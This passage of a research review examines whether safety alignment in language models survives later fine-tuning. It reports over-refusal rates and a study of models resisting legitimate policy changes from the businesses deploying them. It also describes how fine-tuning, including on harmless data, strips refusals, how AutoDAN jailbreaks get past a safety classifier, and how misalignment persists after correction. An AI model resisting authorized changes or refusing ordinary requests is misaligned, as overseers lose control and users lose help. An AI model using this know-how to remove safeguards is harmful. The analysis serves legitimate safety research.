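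This happens because, in the first step, SFT lowers each reply's score in proportion to its current probability. A single refusal with a probability of 90% loses 0.9η, while each of ten refusals at 9% loses only 0.09η. If the new data contain the same replies in the same proportions as the model's own output, D cancels R and the scores don't change on average.

This force lowers the probability of whatever outputs the model currently produces most often, good or bad. The formula has no term for the pretrained model, so the force differs from the one in the elasticity theory, in which the pretrained distribution pulls the model back.

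A stronger force also does not necessarily produce a faster return, because of the outer factor a(1 − a). In the next table, the new data favour neither kind of reply, so D = 0. Each cell gives the rebound force, followed by the resulting change in the aligned share divided by η.

| Aligned share | One refusal | Ten equally likely refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.45 / −0.113 | 0 / 0 |
| 70% | −0.67 / −0.141 | −0.04 / −0.0084 |
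| 90% | −0.89 / −0.080 | −0.08 / −0.0072 |
| 99% | −0.99 / −0.010 | −0.10 / −0.0010 |

With one refusal, the force grows as alignment approaches 100%, but the first step backwards is 14 times smaller at 99% than at 70%. A model that is almost fully aligned should therefore revert slowly at first, then speed up, then slow down. The formula gives a clear reason to avoid narrow alignment, but it does not support a general rule that more strongly aligned models revert faster.

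The result also depends on the assumption that replies don't affect one another. In the full theory, a matrix called the kernel describes how training on one token changes the score of another. If a change to one refusal's score carried over to the other nine at half strength, the force with ten refusals would be −0.44 instead of −0.08. This assumes the same overlap among the unaligned replies and none between the two groups. Ten paraphrases of one refusal may therefore protect a model much less than ten refusals that differ in substance.

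Huang and colleagues assume that the kernel's relative structure stays stable during fine-tuning, and they limit the main result to SFT on small amounts of data. They cannot measure the two forces in a real language model, so they describe their experiments as testing whether the model's behaviour is consistent with the theory.

### Longer training and more varied replies

In their first experiment, Huang and colleagues varied the length of alignment training, the quantity in dispute. They took base models that had received only brief instruction tuning and trained them on safe replies that Qwen3-8B had written for 8,192 risky prompts, then on unsafe replies. Safety returned rapidly to the baseline however long the models had been trained on safe replies. Extra training evidently gave little protection, but Huang and colleagues do not report the reversal of order that Ji and colleagues found.

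The two experiments differ enough that both results could be right. Ji and colleagues varied the number of alignment examples, while Huang and colleagues varied the number of training steps on a fixed set of examples. Huang and colleagues also used a very low learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, in their safety experiments to follow the changes closely. Their results support the milder claim that more of the same alignment training does not make alignment durable.

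The same instability appeared in the opposite direction. After training on deliberately bad advice, models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, a behaviour called emergent misalignment. A few steps of training on good advice removed most of it.

A second experiment tested the prediction about variety. Huang and colleagues paired one set of harmful prompts with four kinds of safe reply:

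- a single fixed refusal;
- a refusal chosen at random from ten sentences;
- replies that Qwen3-8B wrote for each prompt;
- the same replies rewritten in ten styles, such as poetic, technical or witty.

Models trained on more varied replies became safer in the first stage. In the second stage, models trained on narrower replies lost safety faster, even when compared from equal safety scores, so a higher starting point does not explain the difference. The same happened when the second stage used Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, instead of harmful examples.

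Variety may not be the whole cause, because the replies probably also differed in length and in how closely they related to the request, as stock refusals and natural replies did. The cleanest comparison is between one fixed refusal and ten, since all ten are short and say much the same thing. But four of the ten begin with "I'm", two with "Sorry" and two with "I". If all ten are equally common, two refusals chosen at random have a 26% chance of sharing their first word, compared with 10% if all ten began differently. The theory would therefore predict a smaller benefit from variety than the simple example suggests.

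### Faster relearning after apparent loss

Huang and colleagues tested whether alignment training leaves any effect on a model after its safety score has returned to its starting point. They repeated the original alignment training as a third stage, starting from checkpoints whose safety or sentiment scores were within half a percentage point of the baseline. For emergent misalignment, which they measured with only 44 prompts, they allowed a difference of three points.

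Models with a longer first stage relearned faster, although all behaved about the same when the third stage began. This happened with safety, both favourable and unfavourable film reviews, and emergent misalignment. Huang and colleagues call it the rehearsal priming effect. The effect helps developers who want to restore safety, but it also means a model trained out of bad behaviour may pick it up again quickly.

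The theory's explanation is that a score can return to baseline while the mix of replies within each group stays different. Suppose a model refuses half the time both before alignment and after its reversal, but its refusals now resemble the alignment data more closely. The share a is unchanged, but if developers repeat the alignment training, D is larger, so the same data have a stronger effect.

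Huang and colleagues looked for such traces by measuring the probability that Gemma-2-2B assigned to the first-stage data at the matched checkpoints. The table shows the log-probability per token, averaged over their three runs. Values closer to zero mean a higher probability.

| Steps in the first stage | Safe replies | Favourable reviews | Unfavourable reviews | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
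| 0 (base model) | −1.380 | −2.990 | −3.037 | −2.326 |
| 128 | −1.148 | −2.882 | −2.919 | −2.164 |
| 256 | −1.106 | −2.875 | −2.914 | −2.188 |
| 512 | −1.072 | −2.869 | −2.909 | −2.100 |
| 1,024 | −1.044 | −2.863 | −2.902 | −2.143 |

For safe replies, the typical probability of a token rose from about 25% in the base model to 35% after the longest first stage, even though the model was no safer than when it started. For bad advice, the values are less regular but also stay above the base model's.

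Some of the gap from the base model may be unrelated to alignment. Training on any film reviews should make other film reviews more likely, and the base model had not received the second stage. A model trained only on the second stage would have been a better control. The steady rise from 128 to 1,024 steps is more convincing, although longer first stages may also have needed longer second stages to undo them.

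A pull towards the pretrained model would not by itself explain why models with equal scores relearn at different speeds. Huang and colleagues consider the traces compatible with elasticity but argue that the theory alone cannot account for them.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) found even quicker recovery. Training on 500 harmful examples raised the success rate of harmful requests to about 99% on three models. Training on a single safety example then brought the rate back to roughly its original level or below.

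| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before harmful training | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| After harmful training | 98.5% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| After one safety example | 0.0% | 16.4% | 10.3% |

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports similar results after ordinary fine-tuning. Training on ten safety examples reversed the damage from 100 harmless ones, and 50 safety examples reversed the damage from 5,000. Starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also restored much of the safety without training. The paper concludes that fine-tuning had broken the link between recognising harmful intent and refusing, but had left the recognition intact.

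Neither kind of recovery is strong evidence for that conclusion, because the same phrase or a few examples might also make a model refuse if it had never been aligned. Huang and colleagues' experiment deals with this objection better than the other two because it varies the length of the earlier training and matches behaviour before relearning.

### Safety signals inside a fine-tuned model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal states to see whether safety survives further training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) did this with a version of Gemma-2-9B-IT trained to refuse partway through harmful replies. Given the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer, the model refused to continue about 90% of the time. After 50 steps of LoRA training on Alpaca, the rate fell to about 10%.

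This is a clear case of deep alignment that did not last. The alignment's depth was limited from the start, since the model refused only 47% to 61% of the time after 500 harmful tokens. But the refusal rate at 100 tokens fell because of training on ordinary instructions, with no attempt to make the model harmful.

Zhang and colleagues tested what remained by inserting the marker that opens an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and reading the model's internal state at that point. A linear classifier, trained only once, judged from this state whether the reply was harmful. After the ordinary Gemma-2-9B-IT had 1,000 steps of Alpaca training, the classifier still stopped more than 99% of replies with 100-token harmful openings. When the models were instead trained on harmful answers, it stopped about 90% on Gemma and nearly all on Llama-2.

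The result may reflect the fine-tuning more than the strength of the safety signal. The classifier worked equally well on these openings when Zhang and colleagues switched off the LoRA adapter while reading the internal state. They take this as evidence that the original model already contained the signal. It also suggests that the adapter barely changed the relevant features, which would make their survival unsurprising. Training all the weights more heavily would be a harder test.

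The signal was less robust against AutoDAN, an automated method for writing jailbreak prompts. Before fine-tuning, AutoDAN got past the classifier on Gemma in at most 4% of attempts. The rate rose to 34% after 100 steps on Alpaca and 42% after 200 steps. Switching off the adapter reduced these rates to 16% and 28%, so here the adapter did affect the signal.

A model can also recognise harmful text without being inclined to refuse it. It could learn to tell harmful from harmless text in pretraining, which includes plenty of both, and alignment might then teach it what to do with that distinction. The surviving signal would then be knowledge that alignment relies on, rather than alignment itself. Running the same test on base models without safety training would help to tell which is the case. Either way, developers can use the signal to stop a harmful reply, even if the model would have continued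 it.

### Strength, depth and durability

Depth, durability and strength (how often a model currently behaves as intended) are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues' Gemma model had depth but not durability, and Huang and colleagues' models lost safety at different rates despite having equal safety scores.

Besides comparing the share of safety kept, researchers could control for strength by counting the training steps needed to remove half of a model's safety gain over its starting point. In the earlier example, the models that began at 90% and 60% would each lose half their gain after 100 harmful examples, so they would count as equally durable. Testing with both neutral and opposing data would help separate gradual loss from the learning of a new, conflicting behaviour.

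The results would still depend on how the model is trained later. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi and colleagues, 2025) warns that tests can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are, and recommends limiting claims to narrow, well-defined threats. A model that keeps its safeguards through 1,000 training steps at a low learning rate may lose them quickly at a higher one.

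Current evidence does not support the general claim that stronger alignment reverts faster. Ji and colleagues found this pattern in small models on two simple tasks. But in an imperfect comparison, OpenAI's trait-trained model lost much less of its broader good behaviour under harmful fine-tuning than a model without that training. The results agree more on the narrower claim that repeating the same alignment examples for longer does not reliably make their effects last.

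Durability can also vary between behaviours in the same model. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) calls alignment "selectively sticky" because models resisted some legitimate instructions from the businesses deploying them, even though fine-tuning can easily weaken safety. Further LoRA training did not consistently reduce this resistance, and in some conditions increased it. A developer may therefore have to make a model's refusals harder to remove while making some other habits easier to change.

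## Keeping alignment through later training

Developers often keep training a model after aligning it, for example to teach it a company's procedures or a new programming language. Alignment is then the old task, and the new training may erase it. The tools for preventing forgetting can protect alignment too. The one change is that π_ref in the KL penalty is now the aligned model, rather than the model before alignment as in preference tuning.

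KL penalties, EWC and replay of a model's own answers preserve mistakes as well as good behaviour. If the new training rewards neither refusing nor complying, a model trained with a KL penalty will keep refusing to help build a weapon, but it will also keep wrongly refusing to explain how to kill a computer process.

### Loss of safety from harmless data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless data can make it less safe. Qi and colleagues later proposed shallow alignment as an explanation. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem in models that process sound. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other proposed explanations, including similarity between the fine-tuning data and the alignment data, and elasticity.

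In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) used LoRA to train two instruction-tuned models on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They tried all six task orders and tested the models on 240 harmful requests. Both models became less safe under every order. On average, the share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B.

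Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order of the datasets, and it was highest when the science questions came last. When the science questions came first, the rate rose only to 10.4% after training on them, so the damage from a dataset depends on the training that came before it.

Llama also wrongly refused fewer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, down from 72.4% to 12.3%. Much of the loss of safety may therefore be a general shift towards answering both harmless and harmful prompts.

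### Protecting the original model's mistakes

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also compared two forms of replay, distillation and supplied replies. Both mixed the same 500 prompts, 350 harmful and 150 harmless, into the 5,000 examples for each task. With distillation, they penalised differences between the new model's output scores and the original model's. With supplied replies, they trained the model to imitate refusals of the harmful prompts and helpful answers to the harmless ones. The table shows averages over three of the six orders. "Harmful" is the percentage of harmful requests the model fulfilled, and "over-refusal" is the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts it refused.

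| Training | Mistral: harmful | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: harmful | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| With distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| With supplied replies | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| With both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Distillation kept both models close to their original behaviour. Llama still refused harmful requests, but it also still refused most of the harmless prompts, and Mistral still fulfilled nearly half of the harmful requests. The team had chosen replay prompts that the original model handled correctly, so the model did not copy these mistakes directly from them. Staying close to the original on those prompts evidently kept its behaviour similar on others.

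Replay with supplied replies made both models much safer than the originals, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harmless prompts, partly because of the mix of prompts. When the team used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts with the combined method, Mistral's over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 points in the two orders they tried, while harmful replies rose by 1 to 6 points. Scores on the three new tasks were about the same with every method, so neither form of replay visibly hurt new learning.

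A measurement of Mistral's internal states shows that closeness to the original model is a poor test of safety. The team found the direction that best separated the states for harmful and harmless prompts, then checked how far training had rotated it. The cosine with the original direction was 0.74 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.72 after training with supplied replies, yet one model fulfilled 69.6% of harmful requests and the other 1.0%.

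### Choosing training samples by their gradients

Developers can also leave out the new examples that do the most damage. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, published in April 2026, ranks examples by the size of their gradients, which shows how strongly each one pushes on the weights. For each batch, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the loss on every example, and drop those more than one standard deviation from the mean. This leaves about 68% of them.
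2. Compute the size of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. Train only on the examples closest to the median size, up to 20% of the original batch.

The examples with large gradients tended to have very short answers, such as a category label, where the aligned model would have written at length. In a first test, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 examples from a harmless instruction dataset. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, to 12.7% with random examples, and to 5.8% with medium-gradient examples.

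Three models were then trained in sequence on general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. O-LoRA gives each task an adapter whose directions are perpendicular to those of earlier adapters. Each cell in the table gives the success rate of harmful requests, then the average task score, both averaged over the training stages.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
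|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 / 59.1 | 44.2 / 46.5 | 16.6 / 54.2 |
| Random examples | 31.1 / 58.9 | 31.9 / 46.8 | 11.8 / 55.0 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 / 61.0 | 43.6 / 46.4 | 17.8 / 54.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 / 59.5 | 40.2 / 46.2 | 14.1 / 55.0 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 / 55.7 | 23.3 / 47.9 | 6.8 / 58.8 |
| Medium gradients | 10.2 / 60.9 | 18.3 / 46.4 | 6.0 / 58.1 |

Choosing medium gradients gave the safest model in all three cases. Task scores were higher than with ordinary fine-tuning for both Qwen models and 0.1 points lower for Llama-3.1-8B. The KL penalty barely helped, perhaps because it covered only the training prompts, as with InstructGPT.

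The task scores combine new tasks with earlier ones, so better retention could hide slower learning. Choosing the smallest gradients instead of medium ones made the models even safer but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points, which is some evidence of slower learning. The method also needs 51% more computation.

It is less clear why the method works. Limiting the size of all gradients reduced the success rate on Qwen2.5-7B only from 36.7% to 31.2%, so the paper concludes that the particular examples matter, not just the size of the updates. This is weak evidence because the optimizer, AdamW, already rescales gradients before each update. Training on all the examples with a lower learning rate would be a better comparison.

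### Limiting change to the first tokens

Qi and colleagues restrict how each reply begins instead of selecting examples. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, six updates raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed the most. They therefore designed a loss that mainly limits change at those positions. For token y_t of a training response, it is

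−(2/β_t) · log σ( β_t · log( π(y_t) / π_aligned(y_t) ) ),

where both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. Let ρ be the ratio π/π_aligned, or how many times more likely the token has become. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by

w = 2 / (1 + ρ^β_t).

At first ρ = 1 and w = 1, so training starts out like ordinary SFT. As the token becomes more likely, w falls, and a larger β_t makes it fall faster. Qi and colleagues used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, which gives these weights:

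| Increase in the token's probability | First token | Tokens 2 to 5 | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 100 times | 0.18 | 0.0002 | 0.77 |

A token with a probability above 10% cannot become ten times as likely, so the strongest restrictions apply to openings that the aligned model would hardly ever write, such as "Sure" in reply to a harmful request.

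The next table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each harmful rate should be compared with the original model's 1.5%.

| Training data | Harmful replies, ordinary | Harmful replies, constrained | Task score before training | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
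| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint kept the model safe with little loss of performance on summaries and database queries. In mathematics, it reduced the improvement from training by about a quarter, even though ordinary training on mathematics had done little harm to safety. On Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the constraint caused almost no loss of performance, but training on harmless data had hardly weakened that model's safety.

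The method preserves shallow alignment without deepening it, so the model should be about as likely as before to continue a harmful opening that someone supplies. Deeper alignment may itself offer some protection. The model that Qi and colleagues had trained on harmful openings also lost less safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, though it remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

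### Safety material in pretraining

Developers can also address safety much earlier, during pretraining, most simply by removing harmful text. But in *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can infer harmful answers from harmless facts. They trained small models on an invented world of drugs and their effects, leaving out every sentence that named a drug to use for causing a given injury but keeping sentences about side effects. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still answered 43.2% of harmful questions. Removing the sentences about side effects as well brought this close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

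Their own method inserts a short judgement after each passage of up to about 100 words, marking it as safe or unsafe. The model learns to add these judgements as it writes and to stop after marking a passage unsafe. In the invented world, this reduced harmful answers to 2.2%, with 75.0% accuracy on harmless questions.

The team then pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of web text containing such judgements. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model fulfilled almost no harmful requests. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it fulfilled 7%, compared with over 75% for a model without the judgements. But this protection required the company running the model to mix about 30 safety examples into the new data and start every reply with the marker that introduces a judgement. Without these measures, the model fulfilled 20.75% of harmful requests after fine-tuning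 on mathematics and 79.5% after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

A model that learned to write judgements only in post-training also stayed safe after the mathematics training, so starting in pretraining was not necessary for protection against harmless data. Starting in pretraining did help when the later training used harmful data.

#### Durability at equal capability

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that safety material in pretraining can make alignment more durable without reducing capability. The material included refusals and harmful passages rewritten to explain the dangers. Models trained only on safe text until the material was introduced, which was at the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or never. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the models that received the material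 from the 20% point were safest under ordinary sampling. Average scores on seven benchmarks ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model that received the material from the start scored highest.

However, these models were weak, and none solved more than 7.4% of the school mathematics problems in the capability tests. Models that started on the safety material earlier also saw more of it, although more material did not always make a model safer. Models given the material partway through pretraining were already safer before the mathematics training, which may explain part of their final advantage.

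*Alignment Pretraining* shows why the starting point matters. The team added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, about 1% of the total, to the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. After post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, this model chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 34% for a standard model. The team then trained both models on 1.86 million conversations about multiple-choice questions and Python code. Neither model's behaviour changed much, so the first kept its advantage, but its alignment was no more durable than the standard model's. Neither showed the rebound that elasticity would predict.

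Training on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all the models in that study broadly misaligned, regardless of their pretraining data. The models with added documents also scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven capability benchmarks.

Replaying a small amount of safety data during later training may preserve refusals better than teaching values during pretraining. When Minder and colleagues mixed 3,000 safety examples into their chemistry training, direct harmful requests still succeeded only about 2% of the time for every model, including models that had never seen the reflections on values during pretraining. So far, there is clearer evidence that such pretraining raises the level of alignment than that it slows the loss of alignment at equal capability.

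### When developers need to change a model

Durability becomes a problem when developers discover they have trained a model to do the wrong thing. Gradient-based selection may filter out a correction, because a correction contradicts what the model would have said and so tends to produce a large gradient. The constraint on early tokens would also slow a correction that requires a very different opening.

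Developers can switch off both methods to make a correction, but so can anyone else who has the weights. Lasting protection in the weights would also hold against outsiders, but it could make the developers' corrections harder. If reinforcement learning entrenches behaviour, as Jagadeesh and colleagues think possible, it could also entrench behaviour that developers later regret.

Bad behaviour can survive training meant to correct it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models that gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. Further training on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies brought the rate of such answers close to zero on a standard test. But that test missed some remaining misalignment. When the prompt set up a coding context similar to the original training data, a corrected model still often gave misaligned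 answers to two of the eight questions.

#### Alignment inertia

*Alignment Inertia*, a September 2026 study by researchers at eBay, examines whether a model will change its decisions when a business with the authority to set policy tells it to. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct whether to remove or allow each of 500 health claims and 500 social media posts. They then gave the models a more permissive policy and, separately, a more restrictive one.

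For the permissive policy, they counted how many of the model's original removals changed to approvals, and for the restrictive policy, how many approvals changed to removals. The override success rate is the share of these decisions that changed, and "alignment inertia" is the share that did not. The table gives the override success rate, first with the policy only in the prompt and then after LoRA training on examples labelled under it.

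| Material and policy | Llama: prompt only | Llama: fine-tuned | Mistral: prompt only | Mistral: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health claims, permissive | 69.4% | 33.1% | 80.0% | 59.0% |
| Health claims, restrictive | 10.2% | 45.2% | 67.4% | 49.5% |
| Posts, permissive | 50.9% | 60.6% | 73.4% | 64.0% |
| Posts, restrictive | 48.0% | 21.3% | 58.1% | 11.6% |

Fine-tuning lowered the override success rate in six of the eight cases, so the researchers conclude that it can make resistance worse. But an unchanged decision is not always resistance, because even the restrictive policy's training labels allow posts that are neither hateful nor offensive. The study's percentages imply that 99 of the 127 posts Llama had first allowed fit that description. With the prompt alone, the model removed 37 of these 99 posts. After fine-tuning, it removed only 5. Among the other 28 posts, removals fell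 from 24 to 22. Judged by the policy's labels, fine-tuning raised the number of correct decisions from 86 to 116, even though Llama's override success rate fell by more than half.

The same problem affects Mistral's fall to 11.6%, since 72 of its 86 posts were neither hateful nor offensive. Three of the other declines followed training on little more than 500 examples, although the researchers had aimed for 1,500. The only remaining decline is Mistral's nine-point drop on posts under the permissive policy, which is weak support for a general claim that fine-tuning increases resistance.

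Some of the resistance to prompts looks real. When the policy said to allow posts that were offensive but not dehumanising, Llama still removed a third of those it had removed before. The evidence from health claims is harder to interpret. Under the restrictive policy, Llama kept allowing 83% of the false claims it had first allowed, but it may have misclassified them as true.

The durability of earlier training is not good in itself. Llama's treatment of offensive posts is durable, but a business running a discussion forum would consider that a fault. A refusal to help build a weapon should survive harmful fine-tuning, while a rule about rude posts should change when someone with authority over it asks. A fair test of durability would put the same model through both kinds of change and fail it if it resisted both equally.
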